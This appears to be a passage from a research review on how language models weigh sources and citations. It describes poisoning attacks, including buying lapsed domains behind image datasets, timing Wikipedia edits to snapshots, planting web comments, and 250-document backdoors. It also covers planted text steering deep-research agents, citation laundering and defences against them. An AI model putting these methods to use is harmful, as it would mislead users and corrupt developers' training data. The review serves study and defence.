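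A larger effect is not necessarily better, because the disputes had no correct answer and how far a model should move depends on how much the sources' records differ and what other evidence there is. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the matter, all six models answered correctly at least 96.8% of the time, so a test with clear answers would have missed these differences. The habits can also be adjusted. Adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence made two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters 39 and 47 points more sensitive to the sources' records than structured evidence alone did.

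Models that search for their own evidence differ just as much. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, replaced the search engine of 12 systems with a generator that varied how trustworthy a document looked independently of whether it was true. The untrustworthy-looking documents had addresses from a list of misleading and fake sites and were written in a matching style. One open-weight system, Search-R1, answered correctly in 78% to 80% of runs however untrustworthy the documents looked. GPT-5-mini, set to reason at length, used up its limit of 100 searches in 63% of runs when every document looked untrustworthy, compared with 32% when every document looked trustworthy.

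Search-R1 lost nothing by ignoring the labels here, because the content was true. When the researchers instead used false documents that looked reliable, the share of correct answers fell almost to zero on a set of questions that models can rarely answer from memory.

### Citations attached to true and false claims

In these tests the models knew little about the disputed facts beforehand, but a citation often accompanies a claim that a model can partly judge for itself. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, studied such claims with AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts covering general knowledge, science, law and medicine. A different benchmark, *AuthorityBench* (2026), tests how models perceive the authority of sources in retrieval. Khurana's group paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, each giving an author, venue and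 year, and compared the responses with those to the same claims without citations. A second model judged whether each response contained false content.

A fabricated citation on a true claim raised the error rate in all seven models tested. The increase was 3.2 points in DeepSeek V3.2, 15 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 19.6 in GPT-5.4 mini and 22.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by as much as 15.6 points.

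When claims were false, fabricated citations lowered the error rate by 6.5 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13.9 in Llama 3.1 8B, and also lowered it in GPT-5.4 mini. They raised it by up to 4.6 points in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and had almost no effect on DeepSeek V3.2.

Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning under the pressure of authority. Simple deference is a poor explanation for Claude, Llama and GPT, because a model that deferred to a citation should accept true claims more often. One would expect more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones if a model treated a citation as a reason to doubt the claim. The researchers similarly suggest that a citation may act as a credibility check in some model families and as an endorsement in others.

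The measurements allow another explanation, because the judge, Qwen3-8B, labelled each response only as hallucinated or not. That label does not distinguish a response that rejects a true claim from one that accepts it and invents details about the cited study. The judge had the correct answers and information about the citations, but could not look up a source.

General knowledge had the highest error rates, between 35% and 77% for true claims with fabricated citations. Those claims came from Wikipedia and had no academic citations, so the researchers borrowed "real" ones from the other three fields. These citations name genuine publications on unrelated subjects, so comparing them with fabricated ones reveals little about the value of real support. Four of the seven models also ran on only a 15,000-prompt subset.

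The paper describes true claims with fabricated citations as the worst condition for every model, but according to its figures, this is wrong for Gemma 3 4B. The model had an error rate of 24% in that condition and 42% on false claims with no citation.

### Why source type mattered and venue prestige did not

AuthorityBench also sorted 480 journals and other venues into four tiers of prestige. Error rates differed between tiers by only 0.5 to 3.7 points, and they did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. This result need not conflict with the ranking in *Whose Facts Win?*, because the two experiments tested different things.

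The government agency and the social media user were different types of source, set directly against each other. The facts were invented, so the label was almost the only thing that could decide the answer. AuthorityBench instead gave the model one citation at a time, usually with a claim on which it already had some information. A famous journal might raise a model's confidence from 80% to 85% without changing its answer. That would count as five points in the preference score, but the judge would record no change.

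*Whose Facts Win?* also gave a newspaper's circulation as a number beside its name, whereas in AuthorityBench a model had to know a journal's standing in its field to respond to prestige. Half the AuthorityBench citations came from a different field from the claim, and a leading medical journal is not an obvious authority on a point of law. Whether the fields matched could matter far more than prestige. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate on legal claims was 7% with legal citations and 36% with citations from other fields.

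The effect of a source's authority can change direction depending on the claim. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) attributed claims to sources of increasing authority, up to the World Health Organization (WHO). On clearly false claims, all four models moved towards the claim as authority rose, by one to two points on the study's scale at the highest level. On absolutist claims, they moved further away as authority rose, and Llama's shift reached three points when the source was the WHO. A model may treat the attribution as a reason for doubt because the WHO seems unlikely to make such a claim. Averaging results across both kinds of claim could hide the effect of authority.

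The null result in AuthorityBench therefore shows that changing the named venue rarely changed whether the judge found an error, but not that models ignore prestige. A direct test would present conflicting claims about an invented fact, attributed to two journals of different standing in the same field.

### Labels made of plain text

An unsupported claim that an answer has been verified can lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions with and without a note attributing a specific wrong answer to a verified source. The note changed 45% of GPT-5.4's correct answers to that wrong answer and 88% of Grok 4.20's, but only 0.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Of the wordings tested on the five open-weight models, the claim of verification changed the most answers and the most hesitant wording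 changed the fewest.

The same wrong answer influenced some models much less when it came from a user claiming expertise. The user's version left Grok 4.20's error rate almost unchanged and slightly lowered GPT-5.4's, while the note about a verified source raised Grok 4.20's by 80 points and GPT-5.4's by 35. Kumar and Chopra conclude that developers need to test deference to sources separately from the better-known tendency to agree with users.

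In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) used prompts saying that a source had chosen a particular wrong option. Across four models, attributing the choice to a subject expert changed 41.1% of initially correct answers to that option, and attributing it to most people changed 12.5%. They point out that such a change is not always unreasonable, because a model that had guessed correctly might be right to yield to an expert.

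They also stated how often the source was correct, so the results can be compared with the likelihood ratio. If a question has ten options and a source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the choice of a source that is right 20% of the time is still evidence for that option, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that each model changed to the source's wrong option.

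| Stated reliability | Likelihood ratio with ten options | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 | 2.6% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 9 | 2.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 81 | 20.3% | 58.6% | 9.6% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to the stated reliability, and Claude did so mainly at 90%. Qwen followed the source about equally often at every level, although the evidence was 36 times stronger in the last row than in the first. GPT-5.4 changed few answers at any level, which could mean either that its confidence in its first answers was well founded or that the stated reliability had little effect on it. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not measure each model's confidence in its first answer.

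The stated reliability was also false, since the researchers made up the source and gave it a wrong answer every time. In all these experiments the label was plain text in the prompt, and the model could not check it. The registries in *Whose Facts Win?* did not exist, yet models gave them the weight of a government source. The follower counts, past records and claims of verification were just as easy to make up. GPT-6 Sol followed the better record so consistently that whoever wrote the records could determine its choice.

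## False claims placed on websites that models trust

The labels in those experiments were invented, but a false claim can also reach a model under a real label. Every editor's work on Wikipedia appears under Wikipedia's address, and readers' comments on a newspaper's articles appear under the newspaper's address. A system that judges text by its address trusts these edits and comments because of the reputation the site earned with other content. A false claim can enter when a developer collects text for training or when a model fetches pages to answer a question.

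### Planted text in training data

Developers often share large image collections as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that when a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve different images from the listed addresses. The researchers examined ten collections and found that in August 2022 a buyer with $1,000 could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each. Earlier experiments had altered a model's behaviour by changing 0.01% of its training data. The researchers found no sign that anyone was exploiting this weakness.

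Wikipedia's volunteers undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, which preserve any false edit present at the time. Because the snapshots followed a predictable schedule, an attacker could time an edit so that a snapshot included it before volunteers undid it.

For the image lists, Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a hash of every image, and six of the ten collections did so. Checking the hashes reveals any change to an image since the maintainer compiled the list, but it also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. For Wikipedia, they proposed collecting articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to undo the bad ones. Neither remedy catches a false statement that was there from the start and that moderators missed.

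Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training collection. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether planted text could also get in through readers' comments on ordinary websites. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of real pages, rather than posting on live sites, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's published filters.

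| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filters for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The filters score a page as a whole, so a planted comment can pass because of the quality of the article above it. Pages with planted comments passed all the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The researchers did not consider this difference significant. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on a page, but they never reached the training data because their content loads separately and is not in the stored copies.

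Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of crawled pages is more than Wikipedia's share. The comparison is loose, since one figure is a percentage of pages before filtering and the other is a percentage of documents after it. They also count every page with comments as open to an attacker, although some sites have protections against automated posting that don't show in a stored copy.

Davies and Gal (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The number was the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger one trained on over 20 times more data. Graf's group estimates that getting 250 documents into a collection through comments would take attempts on 100,000 to a million pages.

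Changing what a model favours seems harder than planting a backdoor. Graf's group trained models of five sizes on web text mixed with planted comments that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text making up 0.001% of the training data raised this rate from 52.5% to 63.7%. After further training as an assistant, on data with no planted text, the rate fell to 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a model never trained on planted text. With 0.1% planted text, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after this further training, and the largest kept less than 15%.

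These models are tiny by current standards, so it is unclear whether the effect would vanish in a large assistant or only become harder to detect. Even the lowest dose for the largest model was roughly half a million tokens, or some ten thousand comments, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could shift a preference.

### Pages that agents fetch for an answer

A model can pick up a false claim through web search even if the claim was never in its training data. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open systems that run many searches and write a report with citations. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs that the systems retrieved were on sites where anyone can post, mostly Reddit. In at least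 10 of the 11 topics, each system retrieved at least one such page for more than one question. Many reports that each seem to rest on a wide search may therefore draw on the same editable page.

The researchers then added roughly one sentence of text promoting an invented product or business to the search result for one such page. Their software made the change before the result reached the agent, so the false text never appeared on the live web.

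| System | Altered result reached the agent | Report named the invented item | Report named it, among runs where the result reached the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the rate as 38% to 51% of reports, but that range comes from the last column. The rate across all runs was 22% to 37%. When the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of short search results, the planted text made up less than 4% of what they retrieved, but they still named the item in 30% to 53% of the runs that included that text.

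Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it came up, so it was hardly weighing sources. In runs that included the planted text, 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, named an invented alternative to a roadside-assistance club, but at most 30% named an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers conjecture that the model was more sceptical of an unknown currency.

All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead. Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant publishing false claims on the live web. They could only count how often these agents cited user-written pages. Gemini Deep Research did so in 12.1% of cases, and OpenAI Deep Research in 3 of 748.

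After a draft of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that people were already trying to influence AI answers through the forum's pages and changed their moderation. The researchers then ran 460 questions of the kind people ask on such forums, and an invented compound appeared in 10% of the reports. The researchers did not measure how long a planted post would survive moderation, and removal of such posts could lower all these rates.

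*Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 4,200 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Flash 2.0 to 280 questions about Japanese and American political parties. It sorts the cited sites by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there: low difficulty for social platforms and personal sites, medium for news outlets, and high for universities and governments. The party's own website, counted separately, received 61% to 63% of citations in answers about Japan, but 44% (GPT-5), 28% (Claude) and 27% (Gemini) in answers about the United States.

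The study's summary gives the share of low-barrier sites as about 30%. That matches Gemini's answers about the United States (30.9%), but the share was 19.9% in Gemini's answers about Japan and 7.2% in OpenAI's. In OpenAI's answers about the United States, it cannot have been above 8%, because other kinds of source made up at least 92%.

*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu, 2026) includes a second round that used 3,861 answers from May 2026. GPT-5 cited low-barrier sites in at most 0.1% of cases, while Gemini Flash 2.5 did so in 12.9% of cases for the United States and 17.2% for Japan. The questions, the parties and the Gemini version had all changed since the first round, so the two rounds do not establish a trend.

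The second round also showed that the party in power received fewer citations to its own site. In GPT-5's American answers, 10.3% of citations for the Republicans went to the party's own site, compared with 86.8% for the opposition parties. Claude and Gemini cited the Republicans' own site in 0.9% of cases. Telling the system about the user's political views made almost no difference.

Neither round included a search for planted content. A site that anyone can write on may well be accurate. Outsiders can't easily alter a party's own website, but it is not a neutral guide to the party's record. The barrier to altering a site measures the opportunity for forgery, which bears on *f* in the likelihood ratio, but does not measure honest error or bias.

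### An invented world champion

Ron Stoner described on his website how he got several leading chatbots to name him when he asked who the world champion of 6 Nimmt! was. The card game is real, but it has no world championship. He bought a domain name for about $12 and used it to publish a press release, written by a language model, about an invented victory in Munich in January 2025. He then added a paragraph about the championship to the game's Wikipedia article, citing only the new site. The work took him about twenty minutes.

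The site and the article appeared to confirm each other, although he had written both. In Goldman's terms, the Wikipedia paragraph was a copy that added no new evidence. Its label was still accurate because the text was on Wikipedia.

The case is good evidence that chatbots with web search can repeat a made-up claim when nobody else has written on the subject. It is weaker evidence about Wikipedia's role, because Stoner reports no test with the website alone. Another hoax suggests that a website can be enough by itself. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a technology journalist who published an article on his personal site ranking himself first among reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. That speed suggests they found the article through web search rather than through the training data that Schneier's title refers to, since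 training a new model takes far longer.

Stoner predicted that his title would also enter the training data of future models, because developers widely use Wikipedia and the edit had survived since early 2025. He did not test this. Wikipedia's editors removed the paragraph within minutes after he published the story, so the claim was easy to expose once somebody had a reason to look. The claim did not contradict anything the chatbots had already learned, so the result is not evidence of how they would handle a false statement about a well-documented subject.

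### Imitated outlets and sites written for machines

Stoner's site was new, and the only reputation it could borrow was Wikipedia's. The Doppelganger operation borrowed the reputations of existing news organisations. According to the second study by Mochizuki and colleagues, who cite the research group EU DisinfoLab, it used more than 700 fake news sites that copied the designs of legitimate media. This is forged provenance, and a reader or model that judges a site by its masthead and layout may mistake a copy for the original. Software can tell them apart by checking the web address against a list of known outlets, because a copy cannot share the original's exact address.

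The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, relies on volume. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 sites that only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on training a language model, puts their output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024 and cites investigators who concluded that the main aim was to flood the training data of AI models. Critics call this "LLM grooming".

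Claims from Pravda sites can also reach a model under a more trusted source's name. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents citations of Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in notes that X users had attached to posts. A model that reads one of these Wikipedia passages sees Wikipedia's address before the Pravda citation.

Researchers disagree about how much of this reaches chatbot users. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from the following month, found a far lower rate. Its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from each of two countries, and got 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34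 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both, using a Pravda link to support the claim.

The auditors criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. But the two rates also depend on the mix of questions each group asked. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from the ten narrowly worded questions, five of them NewsGuard's own, and none from the three about widely debunked claims.

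The auditors conclude from this pattern that the cause is "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and they find little evidence of grooming. They argue that successful grooming would have led to Pravda citations across all kinds of questions. This follows if grooming means changing a model's general beliefs, but a network that published on subjects nobody else covers, so that searches would find it, would produce the same pattern. The auditors acknowledge that somebody may create a data void on purpose. An article in Lawfare similarly describes how the Russian operation Storm-1516 spreads stories so widely across fringe outlets that they fill the search results for a subject.

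The audit shows that a user who asked an ordinary question about the war was unlikely to see these claims. But of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support the claim, only one explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation, and a third of them presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

State media that publish under their own names may affect models more than sites that hide their source. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents 118 million state-media articles, finds that such outlets make up as much as 17.8% of the web text available for training in Uyghur. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. That difference could have several causes, but models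 also reproduce state media's wording. Messing, one of the study's researchers, later reported that newer models complete memorised phrases, including those from state-coordinated media, at substantially higher rates than the models in the original study. An accurate source label would help only if the model kept it, and developers usually discard web addresses before training.

### A disease from two fake papers

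Scholarly papers are generally seen as more trustworthy than most websites, but some servers post them without peer review. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, used such a server to test chatbots with bixonimania, an eyelid condition she had made up. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she posted a few blog posts and unreviewed papers under the name of an invented author at an invented university. The text stated that the whole paper was made up and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

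Chatbots repeated the false claim about bixonimania anyway, including Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine. When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms without naming the disease, chatbots suggested real conditions first and bixonimania only after she ruled those out. Stoner's title worked in roughly the same way, with the false claim appearing once better-supported answers had run out.

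*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the papers in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their article. The citation laundered the claim by attaching it to a real journal. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made models more confident that the disease was real, but she does not compare their answers before and after it appeared.

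She had planned the test around Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Some chatbots also search the web, so it is impossible to tell from their answers alone whether they had learned the claim in training or looked it up. This matters for cleanup because the server's removal of both papers should help with searches but does not erase the claim from a model that already learned it from them.

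### Blocklists, fluency tests, authority scores and clusters

The simplest defence is to leave bad sources out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a training process that excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. Excluding domains works against a network that publishes only on its own sites, but it doesn't remove the same claims when they appear elsewhere.

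Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, examined 2,183 search results in nine languages, collected in January 2024. Trained readers judged whether each page supported a particular pro-Kremlin narrative, and 388 pages did. A blocklist merged from four public lists of propaganda sites missed most of them, because supporting pages also appeared on mainstream outlets. About 20% of the pages from news and government sites supported a narrative, compared with 33% from social media and 3% from Wikipedia.

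Judging the text itself worked better. The best language model reached an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean finding every supporting page with no false alarms. Smaller models often mistook a page that discussed a narrative for one that endorsed it. The human readers made the same mistake and agreed only moderately with each other, so some of the remaining error may be due to the task rather than the models.

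Zhang and colleagues tried blocking eight user-written platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, in Co-STORM. This removes the route they had studied, but they object that it degrades the reports. In their measurements, quality fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, and the average number of pages retrieved fell from 12.5 to 10.2. They argue that an automatic score does not capture the loss of first-hand experience. This is plausible for a question about restaurants, but they did not measure it. A fixed list also misses other sites that accept posts, as well as compromised sites that do not accept them.

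The other filters failed more clearly. One common method looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, since some older attacks produced garbled passages. Here the planted text was more fluent than genuine posts, so the filter would have removed the genuine posts first. Even when the test was reversed to flag more fluent text, the best of three detectors ranked a planted snippet above a genuine one only 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

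The researchers also compared finished reports and found that a manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on different questions resembled one another. That is an easy standard to meet, and comparing two clean reports on the same question would have given a fairer baseline. A working system would also have no clean report to compare with. The researchers estimated that having a language model inspect every user-written result would require 7% to 11% more model calls, but they did not test how well it would work.

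Authority scores are meant to rate a page's publisher without a list. AuthGR estimates authority from a page's text and a screenshot, including its layout and the density of its advertisements. Mochizuki and colleagues object in their second study that Doppelganger's sites copied these features. They extend the objection to TrustRAG, which tries to remove malicious documents by clustering the retrieved documents and comparing them with the model's internal knowledge. An attacker, they argue, can shape content to pass any test that looks only at content. They did not run either method against imitation sites, so the size of the weakness is unknown. Checking against the model's internal knowledge would have helped little with Stoner's championship or bixonimania, because there was no earlier information about either for a model to learn.

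Most of these defences assess a whole site or page, but the planted text often occupied only a small part of one. Graf and colleagues propose separating readers' comments from the article during text extraction, then either discarding the comments or filtering them separately. They also suggest giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing successive copies of a page to find text that outsiders have added. They have not tested these measures. Separating the comments would give each one its own source label, so it would no longer be accepted because of the article's credibility.

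## Answers that cite a trusted source for a false claim

A model's answer can attribute a false claim to its actual source, as with the planted Reddit text, or to a document that never made it. Many assistants put a numbered marker after each claim to show which retrieved document it came from. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that citations raise users' trust even when users do not check them.

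### How a citation gets into an answer

The search component's choice of documents limits what the model can cite. In most systems, the model then generates citation markers the same way it generates the words of its answer. Other systems add citations after the text is finished. A checking step may follow. In *VeriCite* (2025), for example, a model drafts an answer, checks which passages support it, and writes a final version with merged citations.

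None of these steps guarantees that the marker names the document the claim came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. A model asked for the capital of Germany may remember the answer from training, write "Berlin", and then cite whichever document agrees. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and Wallat and colleagues call the process post-rationalization.

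In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what determines whether a model cites. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the same questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how its tendency to begin a citation changed. For a question about the capital of Uganda, this tendency depended heavily on whether the document and the question both named Uganda. Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or stop the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. Copying the activity at the answer itself had less effect.

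This suggests that whether the model cites a source depends partly on matching names, through a process separate from the one that produces the answer. The researchers have not yet established that separation, because they did not trace how the model produced its answers. When they strengthened the components behind citation, accuracy on harder questions with several documents also rose, from 55% to 64%. They studied only one model, and located the components using prompts with a single document.

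### How often citations follow the wording

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by copying a few words from a model's answer into a different document and asking the question again. The added words gave the model no new evidence, so a faithful citation should not have changed. Command R+, a model built for RAG, cited the altered document in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random. The study's summary reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and Khurana and colleagues repeat this as a figure for RAG systems in general. The 57% figure comes from one model and one version of the test, and it counts only answers in which the original wording reappeared.

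Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B without that restriction. They also measured how often the model cited the same document when nobody had added the words. The two rates differed by 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percentage points on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and by 2.9 points on a set based on other web text.

This control matters most for documents that the model already cites for another claim. Without the change, the model cited 100% of these somewhere in its answer, so the rate of 79% to 90% after the change is not strong evidence of post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the same claim, the effect was 11 to 20 points.

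They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on web text, though the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more. The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the rewards did not depend on whether a citation named the document the agent had used.

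These rates measure how easily a citation moves, which is not quite the same as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered document contains some of the answer's words, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the documents.

### A wrong answer under a trusted name

*CiteShade* shows how an attacker can exploit this looseness. It tested six open-weight models on two sets of 100 questions, most of which required combining facts from several documents. Each model received three documents, two genuine and one controlled by the attacker. The attacker wanted the model to give a particular wrong answer and cite a genuine document that supported the right answer and contained no evidence for the wrong one.

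The attack raised the share of answers containing the attacker's chosen error from 1% to 68% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model that the paper examines most closely. The 1% counts one specific error per question, and the model answered only 46% of the questions correctly without an attack. The attacker had much less control over the citation, since only 13% of answers both contained the error and cited the trusted document. The table gives results for the same 100 questions.

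| Model | Cited the trusted document without an attack | Gave the chosen wrong answer under attack | Gave it and cited the trusted document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% |

The paper concludes that a model's vulnerability depends on how readily it cites. Qwen2-VL-2B fits this conclusion because it almost never cites, so it has little chance to cite the wrong document. But among the other five models, the rank correlation between the first and last columns is zero. The conclusion holds better for a simpler version of the attack, in which the laundering rate rose from 6% to 33% across the same five models in the same order.

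The highest rate in the paper, 84% for Gemma, came from a document containing instructions for the model, so it is a case of prompt injection. All six models tested are small, with at most about eight billion parameters, and none is a commercial assistant.

### Removing one source at a time

To find out which document shaped an answer, *CiteShade* removes each one in turn and measures how far the model's probabilities move:

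influence of source *i* = D(answers with all sources, answers without source *i*)

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(a) is the probability of answer *a* with all the sources and R(a) is its probability with one source missing, then D is the sum over all answers of P(a) × ln(P(a)/R(a)). The calculation leaves out the citation markers so that it measures the effect on content. The "causal citation gap" is the highest influence of any source minus the influence of the cited one, so it is zero when the cited source had the most influence.

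Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. Document A, a page that anyone can edit, gives the date as 1962. Document B, from the city archive, describes the architect but gives no date. Document C, an old newspaper report, gives it as 1931. The model answers "1962" and cites the archive.

| Document removed | Probability of "1962" | Probability of "1931" | Influence of the removed document |
|---|---|---|---|
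| None | 80% | 20% | |
| A (editable page) | 5% | 95% | 1.91 |
| B (city archive) | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| C (newspaper) | 95% | 5% | 0.14 |

For document A, the calculation is 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.95) = 1.91. The archive has no influence, so the gap is also 1.91, and the citation misleads the reader about where the date came from. The newspaper has some influence although it contradicts the answer, because the measure shows the size of a document's effect but not its direction.

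The test can also miss a document that did matter. If another page repeated the date 1962, removing either A or that page would change little, because the model could still read the date in the other. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark whose makers had located evidence by masking parts of a page. The benchmark had kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once, but only 37% of those whose fact was repeated.

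One remedy is to average a document's effect over every combination of the other documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this is feasible only for small numbers of documents. Three documents have eight combinations, but 20 have more than a million.

In the removal test on the 13 laundered answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the attacker's document had the most influence in only five. The trusted document had the most influence in seven, although it contained no evidence for the wrong answer. A document can shift a model's probabilities without supporting the answer, as the newspaper does in the example. *CiteShade* counts these seven citations as honest. They would not be faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition, which also requires the cited document to support the answer, and they would mislead a reader just as much.

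According to the paper's summary, the attacker's document drove the answer in every measured case. That result comes from simpler versions of the attack, with 20 wrong answers from each, and it uses a different measure, the change in the probability of the wrong answer alone.

### Checking whether the cited text supports the claim

A more familiar check is to read the cited document and see whether it supports the claim. This would rule out the archive citation in the bridge example, because the page gives no date. In laundering as *CiteShade* defines it, the cited document never supports the claim, so a perfect checker would catch every case.

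*CiteShade* nevertheless argues that such checks are insufficient, and its results only partly support this. The paper's checker, a language model, rejected 11 of the 13 laundered answers, while the removal test flagged six. But when there was no attack, the checker still rejected 29 of the model's 49 answers with citations. A system that used this checker would discard most of its ordinary answers, and a checker this strict would catch many laundered answers by chance.

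The paper treats all 29 rejections as mistakes. Some were, because the errors were concentrated in sentences that named a source but made no claim to check, but others may have been right. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which involved no attacker, found that the cited source supported only 45% to 58% of a small model's cited claims, depending on how much of each source the model could read.

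Larger checkers still make many mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources, many of them deliberately flawed. The models' F1 scores for recognising factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences between models were within the margin of error. If a checker with a score of 0.75 wrongly accepted as many citations as it wrongly rejected, a quarter of the citations it accepted would be unsupported.

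*CiteShade* also objects that the checker reads only the cited document and so cannot identify which document caused the answer. This is true, but a system can withhold an unsupported citation without that information. It does need the information to remove the attacker's document and answer again.

The check also passes citations that are correct but unfaithful, where the document supports the claim but the model didn't use it to reach the answer. These do less harm to a reader weighing the claim, because the document is still evidence for it. But that evidence may be weaker than it looks. A model that already has an answer may cite the one document that supports it and leave out several that don't, and it is easier to find one document that supports a false claim than to find that all of them do.

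### Using the removal test as a defence

*CiteShade* proposes flagging an answer when the gap exceeds a threshold set on ordinary answers, then removing the most influential document and asking the model again. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this reduced laundering from 13% to 7% of answers, with false alarms on about 15% of answers with citations. Accuracy without an attack stayed at 46%. In the seven laundered answers it missed, the trusted document had the most influence, so the gap was zero. A support check might catch these, but the paper does not test the two methods together.

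The model has to process the question once with all the documents and once with each one left out, which takes four passes for three documents and 21 passes for 20 documents. A faster version first ranks the documents by how many words they share with the answer, and needs three or four passes for three documents.

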